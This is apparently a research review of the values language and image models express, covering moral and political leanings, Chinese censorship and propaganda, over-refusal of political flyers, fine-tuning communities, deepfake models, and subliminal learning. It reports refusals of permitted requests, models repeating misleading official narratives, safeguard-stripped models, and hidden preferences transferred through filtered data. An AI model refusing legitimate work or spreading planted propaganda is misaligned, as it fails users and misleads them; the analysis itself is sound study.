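Some of the spread among people is chance, since each person's score is based on about a third as many requests as a model's, but chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers. The models can evidently write traditional answers, but they seldom do so unprompted. In sets of four ordinary answers from one model, at least one was traditional 15% of the time, compared with 60% when the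 researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values".

Closed models from competing companies show a similar lean toward individualism. In Jeripity Venkata's test of advice on personal dilemmas, the replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than expected from local survey answers. The gap was nearly identical for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.89) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.92), and smaller for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.46).

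The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and reversed for Japan, where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. On whether to challenge a manager, all three models were more deferential than the survey answers. The scoring was rough, so the exact sizes of the gaps aren't very reliable, but the test suggests that openness didn't cause the models' shared moral leaning, because closed models have it too.

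### Judgements of political figures

Models from different makers are easier to tell apart when the subject is politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. This avoids asking directly for an opinion, though a model may misjudge the tone of its own writing.

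The researchers labelled each person with the causes they supported or opposed, and averaged the ratings for each label. Models from Western companies gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, minorities and peace. Russian models gave relatively high ratings to supporters of Russia and of traditional morality. Chinese models gave particularly low ratings to critics of the Chinese state. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese and American companies' models answering in English. The American group rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly, while the Chinese group rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more highly.

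That contrast combines the effects of language and maker. In separate comparisons, each had an effect, usually in the same direction. All the regional comparisons are also relative, because the team subtracted each group's average first, so a striking pattern can come from small differences. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter because so many people use the models.

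Companies in the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people who supported progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was the most favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people who championed sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured advocates of central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims at the Chinese market and Alibaba at an international one. If so, the Chinese models that people abroad download most may be among those that express the least distinctively Chinese values.

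### China's content rule

Chinese companies don't decide alone what their models may say about politics. As Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain, the government's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023:

- Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image.
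- Article 17 requires a company whose service could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.
- Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as the one on cybersecurity.

Companies registered 238 services in 2024. The regulator also checks them after registration. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

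If a company trains one model for both its app and its open release, any changes it makes to the weights to comply with Chinese rules for online services also reach people abroad who download the model and run it themselves. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites an experiment in which researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines and found that the censorship was in the model itself.

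Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to each model 100 times. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

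Some of the Chinese models gave misleading answers, which were worse than refusals. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan refused often, but its rate was about 8%, so models that refuse more aren't necessarily less accurate.

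Pan and Xu's results count against some explanations for the Chinese models' higher refusal rate that are unrelated to the rule. Censored Chinese training text probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because asking in English reduced refusals by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were weaker or built for more cautious customers, they should also have refused harmless questions more often, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

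The timing is also weak evidence that the rule caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM that refused least came out before the rule took effect, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference instead. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rule was the cause, but it is still the best explanation available, since it accounts for both which models refuse and which subjects they avoid.

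### Official narratives

A model that answers every question can still repeat a government's official position. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

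Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On average, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it has tested. The same test included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, so by CAISI's description Qwen was less censored than DeepSeek.

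The diversity of values that users encounter across models depends heavily on the language they use. A Spanish speaker who switches from GPT-5 to Kimi probably won't notice much of the Chinese Communist Party's positions, while a Chinese speaker abroad who uses Kimi gets answers close to those people in China get.

DeepSeek's models can also repeat the Chinese government's positions when the question isn't about Chinese politics. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek, asked about the atrocities at Bucha in Ukraine, added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". CEIAS cites a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism.

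CAISI has political reasons to find fault with Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But Pan and Xu, who work at universities, found the same pattern with different questions, so these motives aren't grounds for dismissing CAISI's numbers. CAISI's later reports are less useful on political censorship. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compares abilities in five fields, such as mathematics and software engineering, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, has asked the Commerce Department about reports that officials blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. The lack of newer figures therefore doesn't show that newer Chinese models are less censored.

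### American makers by the same standard

American models also refuse political requests. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten commercial models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with strict speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries.

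The averages hide large differences between models. The researchers made each request for a protest flyer five times, and three models refused as follows (a dash means that Osmonbekov gives no figure):

| Subject of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman | 5 | 4 | – |
| King of Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King of Cambodia | – | 5 | 5 |
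| Donald Trump | 0 | – | 0 |
| King Charles III | 0 | – | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick is an open model, so anyone who downloads it gets these refusals. One refusal included a warning that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the request came from Australia. An American alternative to a Chinese model therefore doesn't help much on this task. Five attempts per leader is a small sample, but results of five out of five and none out of five are hard to attribute to chance.

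Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. American companies can therefore choose to allow such requests, and even Google's own models differ. No American law requires Meta or Anthropic to refuse requests for flyers critical of the king of Thailand. A Chinese company that wants to offer a service at home has much less freedom on the subjects its government cares about. The models can be judged by the same standard even though the reasons for their refusals differ, and those reasons matter little to a user who wants a flyer.

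American companies also make choices that look neutral to many of their customers. Haslett and colleagues point out that a model trained to be "harmless" needs a definition of harm, and that rating corporal punishment as unjustifiable takes a side. Chinese and American models mostly take the same side on this, so a Chinese parent who thinks corporal punishment can be justified will usually find that models from both countries disagree.

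### Why moral answers converge and political ones differ

Models from different makers probably express similar moral values partly because they share training text, much of it in English. Makers also train their models on output from each other's models. In a disclosure quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies deliberately including such answers in the final phase of pretraining.

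The American companies Google, Anthropic and xAI have all accused Chinese firms of training on their models' answers without permission, according to testimony to a House committee in April 2026 by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The accusers compete with these firms, but this kind of training, called distillation, is common in the industry and could explain some of the moral answers the models share.

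Makers also copy each other's training methods. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harm explains why they score so high on care, the moral foundation on which Americans and Chinese people differed most. Nobody has tested these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the borrowed text or methods. Chinese companies may also have tuned their models to attract customers abroad.

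Whatever causes this pattern, Chinese regulation does little to reverse it. Pan and Xu describe enforcement that concentrates on politically sensitive content, so a company has a strong reason to change what its model says about Liu Xiaobo but little reason to change what it says about divorce.

The best evidence on when political differences enter a model comes from comparing base models with the chat versions built from them. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven small open models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and swapped the countries' roles and order. They kept the 31 scenarios in which the answer usually switched to the other country when the question was reversed,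 as it would if a model really preferred one country.

Their score is the logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China, so 0 is neutral and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. These are the results for the Chinese-made models in English:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |

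All three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, moved against China between the base and chat versions, by 0.72 to 2.04. The later training moved the model towards its maker's side in six of the seven families, including both Western and Chinese ones. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen clearly favoured China after that training.

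The Qwen result seems to conflict with Buyl and colleagues' finding that Qwen was relatively international, but they tested a much larger version of Qwen 2.5 and compared it with other Chinese models, so both results may be correct. Bladon and Bent also found that Qwen sided with China far more strongly against Japan or the United States than against Indonesia, so its answers about a trade dispute between China and Indonesia might show little of this preference.

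A forced choice between two countries may also miss some of a base model's leanings, so the near-neutral scores don't prove that pretraining leaves a model unbiased. A study in *Nature*, which Osmonbekov describes, shows that text alone can change a model's politics. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 further training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Similar text is already in open training data. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents of interest in CulturaX, a public dataset.

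This text affects American models as well. When the *Nature* team asked GPT-4o the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude Opus. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) also reports signs of Chinese censorship in every model it covers. Shared web text therefore makes models' political answers more alike too, at least for people who ask in Chinese. It can explain why a model's answers are more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, but not why DeepSeek refuses a third of the questions that GPT-4o answers.

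That difference more likely comes from what companies do after pretraining, which is also the part of training that outsiders can most easily redo. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that said there was.

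## What fine-tuning communities change and what they inherit

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps what people make when they adapt open models. It draws on the labels of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and uses the base-model field to connect each derivative to its parent.

IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family of 146 derivatives. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned models. Two of those five have descendants of their own. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

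### What people make from a base model

Developers often fine-tune a general model for one task, such as sorting customer reviews. Hobbyists train text models to speak as fictional characters and train image generators to draw in a particular style. Others teach a model their own language or merge several models into one, though Laufer and colleagues found that merging is much rarer than fine-tuning.

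Many of these models have little to do with values. The most downloaded model in the dataset is a small classifier that detects sexually explicit pictures. The one with the most direct descendants is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent shared more labels with each other than with the parent. If people changed their models at random, the opposite would be true, so they must tend to make the same kinds of changes. But these are labels such as language, licence and task, some of which software probably fills in, and two models with the same labels could still give different answers about religion.

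Fine-tuners also sometimes drop the original maker's rules. Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, about 15% had different licences, and most of the changes were from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. People who replace it most often choose the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has these rules. Google's terms may still apply, but someone who reads only the new licence wouldn't know about them.

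Derivative models also have shorter descriptions, about half the length of their parents', and about 30% of derivatives have a description labeled as software-generated. Users often have little information about what a contributor changed and why.

### The drift towards English

Laufer and colleagues report an "overwhelming" drift from models that support many languages to models that support only English. Among models that list any language, over 75% list English. Chinese is the next most common, at 4.4%.

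The size of the drift depends partly on the counting method. When a derivative drops a language, the method records a move from that language to each one the derivative lists. Suppose a parent model lists English, French, German and Spanish, and its derivative lists only English. The method records three moves towards English, although the parent already listed English. If fine-tuners kept each language equally often, these moves would cancel out across the dataset. The moves don't cancel out, so the result does show that people who narrow a model's languages usually keep English.

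The drift toward English labels is good evidence of whom fine-tuners have in mind, but much weaker evidence of what their models can do for everyone else. The team compared labels and didn't test what the models could do. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on a few thousand English conversations may label it English, though it still answers well in French. Automatically generated descriptions may also list English by default.

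### Grassroots image models

Civitai, a site where people share image generators and adapters for them, shows what a large community does with open models when it has few restrictions. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 231,252 models and 40.6 million images posted there by January 2025. About 94% of the uploaded models were adapters.

The share of Civitai images rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic seem to count everything above the mildest of the site's five ratings, so the 80% probably includes pictures that are only suggestive. The software that helps assign the ratings may also inflate the figure, since such programs wrongly flag pictures of women more often than those of men.

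The researchers used another program to estimate the gender and age of the people shown in a sample of 40,636 images, chosen to represent the whole period. They found about six women for every man, with an average estimated age of 24 for women and 31 for men. People chose to post these images, so they may not be typical of what people generate at home.

Community fine-tuning also seems to have strengthened a bias in how the base models depict women and men. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most popular full models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, which most of the ten are based on, showed the same bias less strongly. The test was small, with only two one-word prompts and one starting noise pattern.

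To train an adapter, a contributor needs a caption for each picture, and most people let software write them. Wagner and Cetinic looked for traces of this software in the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify it for about 11,000. More than 70% of these had captions in the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image site with many sexual tags and few for nature or art history. Among all the models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had words that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Of the models of real people, 42.6% used Danbooru's tags. Someone who trains a model on photographs of a friend can therefore end up captioning the pictures in the terms of an anime pornography subculture.

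### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Wagner and Cetinic, using a different label, found 33,804 adapters that imitate a real person, or 15% of all adapters. Some of the people imitated aren't famous, including one who had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

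The finding that nearly all the subjects are women comes from a second dataset. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, removed little-used ones and copies, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person and that 2,008 of these (96%) depicted a woman. The sample leaves out models without either term in their names, but the researchers found nearly the same share among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 of which depicted women.

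Making an adapter of this kind takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer, but a fairly small group makes most of them. The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts published one model each, and the rest published 96% of the total, including 975 from a single account. Tips came to about $1,500, or four cents per model, too little to be the reason people made them.

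Among Stable Diffusion models, 11% on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 0.3% on Hugging Face, which bans content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai later banned such models too, but Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation suggesting that about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face. A site's rules influence what its community makes, but the site can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

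Civitai is an awkward case for supporters of openness. The models it hosts widen the range of expressed values, since no leading company sells a product that treats women this way. But these additions come mostly from people with similar tastes, and they harm women who never agreed to take part. People have the most reason to use open models when closed services refuse their requests, so a site like this will attract a disproportionate share of them.

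But about half of its 30 most downloaded adapters are technical aids, such as ones that correct badly drawn hands, and another imitates Chinese painting. The sexual images therefore aren't evidence of what most open-model contributors want, but they show that letting anyone contribute doesn't by itself produce a balanced set of values.

Many derivatives of text models remove refusals, and Stephen Casper of MIT found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*.

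### Which training stage sets a model's stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines when a text model acquires its positions. The researchers trained small Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions taken from the PRISM conversations, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

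A model's value on a topic is the average of those three probabilities, and its drift is the difference between two points in training:

drift = average probability after − average probability before.

The first stage was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. One version of each model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and another from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat model got close to its peak within the first 9% of training.

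The models had picked up the datasets' stances on immigration. About 72% of the WildChat examples on the topic were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and probably few of them expect to change a model's stance on immigration. Someone who picks WildChat for its realistic conversations also gets a model with some of GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position.

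Next came preference training. With the popular UltraFeedback and Anthropic datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found "minimal to no value drift". They explain this by the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and took much the same position. To test the explanation, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on those pairs. These are the changes in support for immigration when the supportive answer was the preferred one, next to the results for UltraFeedback:

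| Training method | UltraFeedback | Pairs with opposite stances |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

PPO trains a separate reward model to score answers and penalises the chat model for moving far from its starting point. DPO trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also relative to its starting point. SimPO doesn't compare the model with its starting point, but its training has little further effect on a pair once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

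The explanation fits DPO very well but not the other two methods. The comparison is rough, because the models may have had different starting points. But "minimal" seems too strong for the ordinary data too, since SimPO's shift of 0.18 is larger than the shift in support that Alpaca produced. On climate change, SimPO's shift was 0.27. It is safer to conclude that example answers change a model's stances quickly, while the effect of preference data depends on the method and on what the pairs contrast.

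A test on much larger models supports the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes fine-tuning versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using Google's example answers and skipping all later stages. The resulting models performed close to the released ones on a range of safety tests, covering behaviour such as cheating and excessive refusals. These tests can't separate the influence of the example answers from that of pretraining.

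### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues used reward models to study what pretraining contributes, which Bhatia and colleagues did not examine. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may already have leanings before it is trained on any human preferences.

The team tested ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Then they compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "family".

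Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized. On average, both groups had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, with five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any fine-tuning.

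The mathematics of reward training shows why this matters. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the starting model answers "freedom" three times as often as "love", and β is 1. The reward for "love" has to be about 1.1 points higher to make the two equally likely, because e^1.1 is about 3. If the reward model comes from the same family and prefers "freedom" by half a point, the ratio instead rises to about 5 to 1. The base model's leaning then counts twice, even though the reward model is supposed to represent people.

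Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data to see whether more human preferences would remove the gap. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely overcome it. A Qwen-based model, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's Llama and Gemma models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

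This study tested one-word answers, which are very different from advice about a marriage, and it covers only two broad kinds of value in detail, but it is still useful evidence about what persists through fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues changed specific stances with examples that took a side on them, whereas the preference data here wasn't chosen to teach anything about agency or communion, and the old leaning survived much of the training. A small contributor who fine-tunes a model on 5,000 comparisons about helpfulness will probably leave such leanings unchanged.

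### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Training data can also pass on a preference that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
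2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says "owl".

A likely explanation is that a model's words and numbers are entangled, so anything that makes "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers slightly more probable. A student model with the same base has the same entanglement, so learning those numbers makes "owl" more probable. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect needs a shared base, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different bases.

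How strongly a student model inherits its teacher's preferences depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest for medium-sized adapters and didn't occur with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that smaller adapters transferred the preference more strongly. Full fine-tuning also transferred it, but needed far more data. They suggest that a small adapter can't fit the numbers in complicated ways, so it learns a simpler solution that includes the teacher's preference.

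This is a problem for hobbyists, because they can afford to train only small adapters. Someone who trains an adapter for Qwen on answers that Qwen wrote also meets the condition of a shared base.

A teacher model's preferences do not reliably pass to a student trained on its output. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with the standard introduction "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" before each example. The student named the wolf up to 50% of the time with that introduction, but only about 13% without it, not far above the original 9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method worked on only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans.

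A related experiment is closer to how contributors work. A teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to what it favours. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when the teacher has a different base model. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the answers, which people and AI judges could often spot, so this probably isn't the same hidden effect, but it shows how hard it is to filter out a preference.

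Google DeepMind similarly reports in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* that removing examples with an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Ai2's filter for "Chinese political values" in Olmo 3's training data probably removed the obvious cases, but it may not have caught everything.

### R1 1776

In early 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version of DeepSeek-R1 named R1 1776, after the year of American independence. According to its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability.

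According to Perplexity's account of its method, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and Perplexity trained a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It then searched its users' questions for matches, using only those from users who had given permission. This produced a dataset of 40,000 prompts, according to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship.

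Perplexity also needed good answers to those prompts, with the reasoning behind them, and says finding them was one of the hardest parts. It hasn't disclosed where it got them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. If another model wrote them, Perplexity may have replaced some of DeepSeek's values in R1 1776 with the other model's.

eWeek describes one change. Asked how independence for Taiwan might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, which included the risk that China would retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 questions, using both people and AI judges, and reported that it was fully uncensored and reasoned as well as before.

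In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) independently tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, searching for topics it refused without relying on a fixed list of questions. The model showed no sign of the censorship at full precision, but when the researchers stored its weights with 8 bits each, it again refused topics that are sensitive in China.

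Perhaps the retraining changed the weights only slightly and rounding undid part of the change, though the test doesn't establish the cause. The test covered only one compressed version of the smaller model, so others may behave differently. But many people run compressed copies, and Hugging Face lists 12 for the full-size R1 1776. A contributor who tests only the original file may not know how the model will behave for most users.

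Meta trained the smaller model's base, Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it into a version of R1. Rager and colleagues found that this version refused to criticise the Chinese Communist Party, although its base was American. Perplexity's version then mostly stopped refusing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". Developers can evidently add refusals on a defined set of topics to a model, and remove them, without replacing the base.

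Perplexity's success was also narrow. It chose prompts on topics that China censors, so there is no reason to think R1 1776 became more willing to write a flyer about the king of Thailand, or less secular in its advice on grief. A hobbyist could collect 40,000 prompts, which is less than 2% of the number Ai2 used for Olmo 3's chat version, but could hardly afford the machines to retrain the full model, which has 671 billion parameters.

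### Products built on Chinese models

Sometimes fine-tuners have little censorship to remove. In *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, asked Zhipu's GLM 5.2 three sensitive questions. Zhipu's own website returned a blank reply to a question about whether 4 June 1989 was a massacre, and rejected another about whether Taiwan is a country. The same model answered freely when a company outside China ran it. Three questions are too few to show that the weights are free of censorship, but the refusals seem to come mostly from filters on the website, which aren't part of the downloaded model.

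A Western company that builds on a Chinese model therefore can't assume either that it has inherited censorship or that it hasn't. Albergotti reports that Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. No one seems to have publicly tested whether Composer 2 kept any of Kimi's political answers. Its users mostly ask for code, so they may seldom notice whether it did.

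But the startup CTGT told Albergotti that banks and other regulated firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because inherited censorship might distort an assessment of, say, China's property market. CTGT benefits from that worry because it sells distilled models that aren't built on Chinese ones. A bank could check for such distortion fairly easily by asking the Chinese original, the adapted model and a model from elsewhere the same questions about property risk.

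### What a small contributor can change

Contributors can most easily change things they can name and illustrate with examples. Twenty photographs are enough to add a person's face to an image generator. A few thousand example answers can probably shift a small text model's stance on immigration, much as a similar number of Chinese state news items shifted Llama 2's political stance. Refusals on known topics are also fairly easy to change, though the changed model needs retesting after compression.

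Broad leanings, such as a preference for freedom over family or for secular over religious advice, are harder to change. They affect answers on thousands of subjects, and contributors may not notice them, especially if they share them. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to mostly close one such gap, but their data wasn't designed for the purpose. A dataset designed to contrast the two values might need far fewer. Bhatia and colleagues' result with DPO suggests this, although DPO only partly reversed a stance when the examples went against what the model had already learned.

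Cost may be less of an obstacle for communities than remembering to train a model on the values they care about. A religious charity with a modest budget could probably fine-tune a model to answer questions about grief from the perspective of its faith. If it fine-tunes the model only to answer questions about opening hours and donations, the model will most likely keep giving the secular advice it gave before.

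## Models built for particular countries, languages and communities

Governments, universities and language communities have tried to build models that serve a whole population. People often call these sovereign models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, define them as models that domestic organisations develop, with data chosen to reflect local languages and values, as an alternative to the dominant English-centred ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these projects need, says that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". A project's ability to do that depends partly on how much of the model it controls.

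### Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus from scratch with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on a public supercomputer, and the telecoms company Swisscom is a partner. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The Apertus team left out pages from websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even if an older crawl had already copied them. Control over the data also gave Apertus far more languages than most models have. The remaining text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it isn't in English. But the team apparently chose little of the text for being Swiss. The multilingual text comes from FineWeb-2, a companion to Hugging Face's FineWeb, and an appendix lists possible Swiss sources that the team didn't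 use for pretraining.

The Swiss values come in later, through the Swiss AI Charter, which the team wrote for controversial subjects. It has 11 articles and is a little over two pages long. Some of its clauses are recognisably Swiss. The model should seek consensus rather than "winner-take-all outcomes", prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Other clauses would suit almost any chatbot, such as the requirement to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a phrase that Anthropic's researchers made popular.

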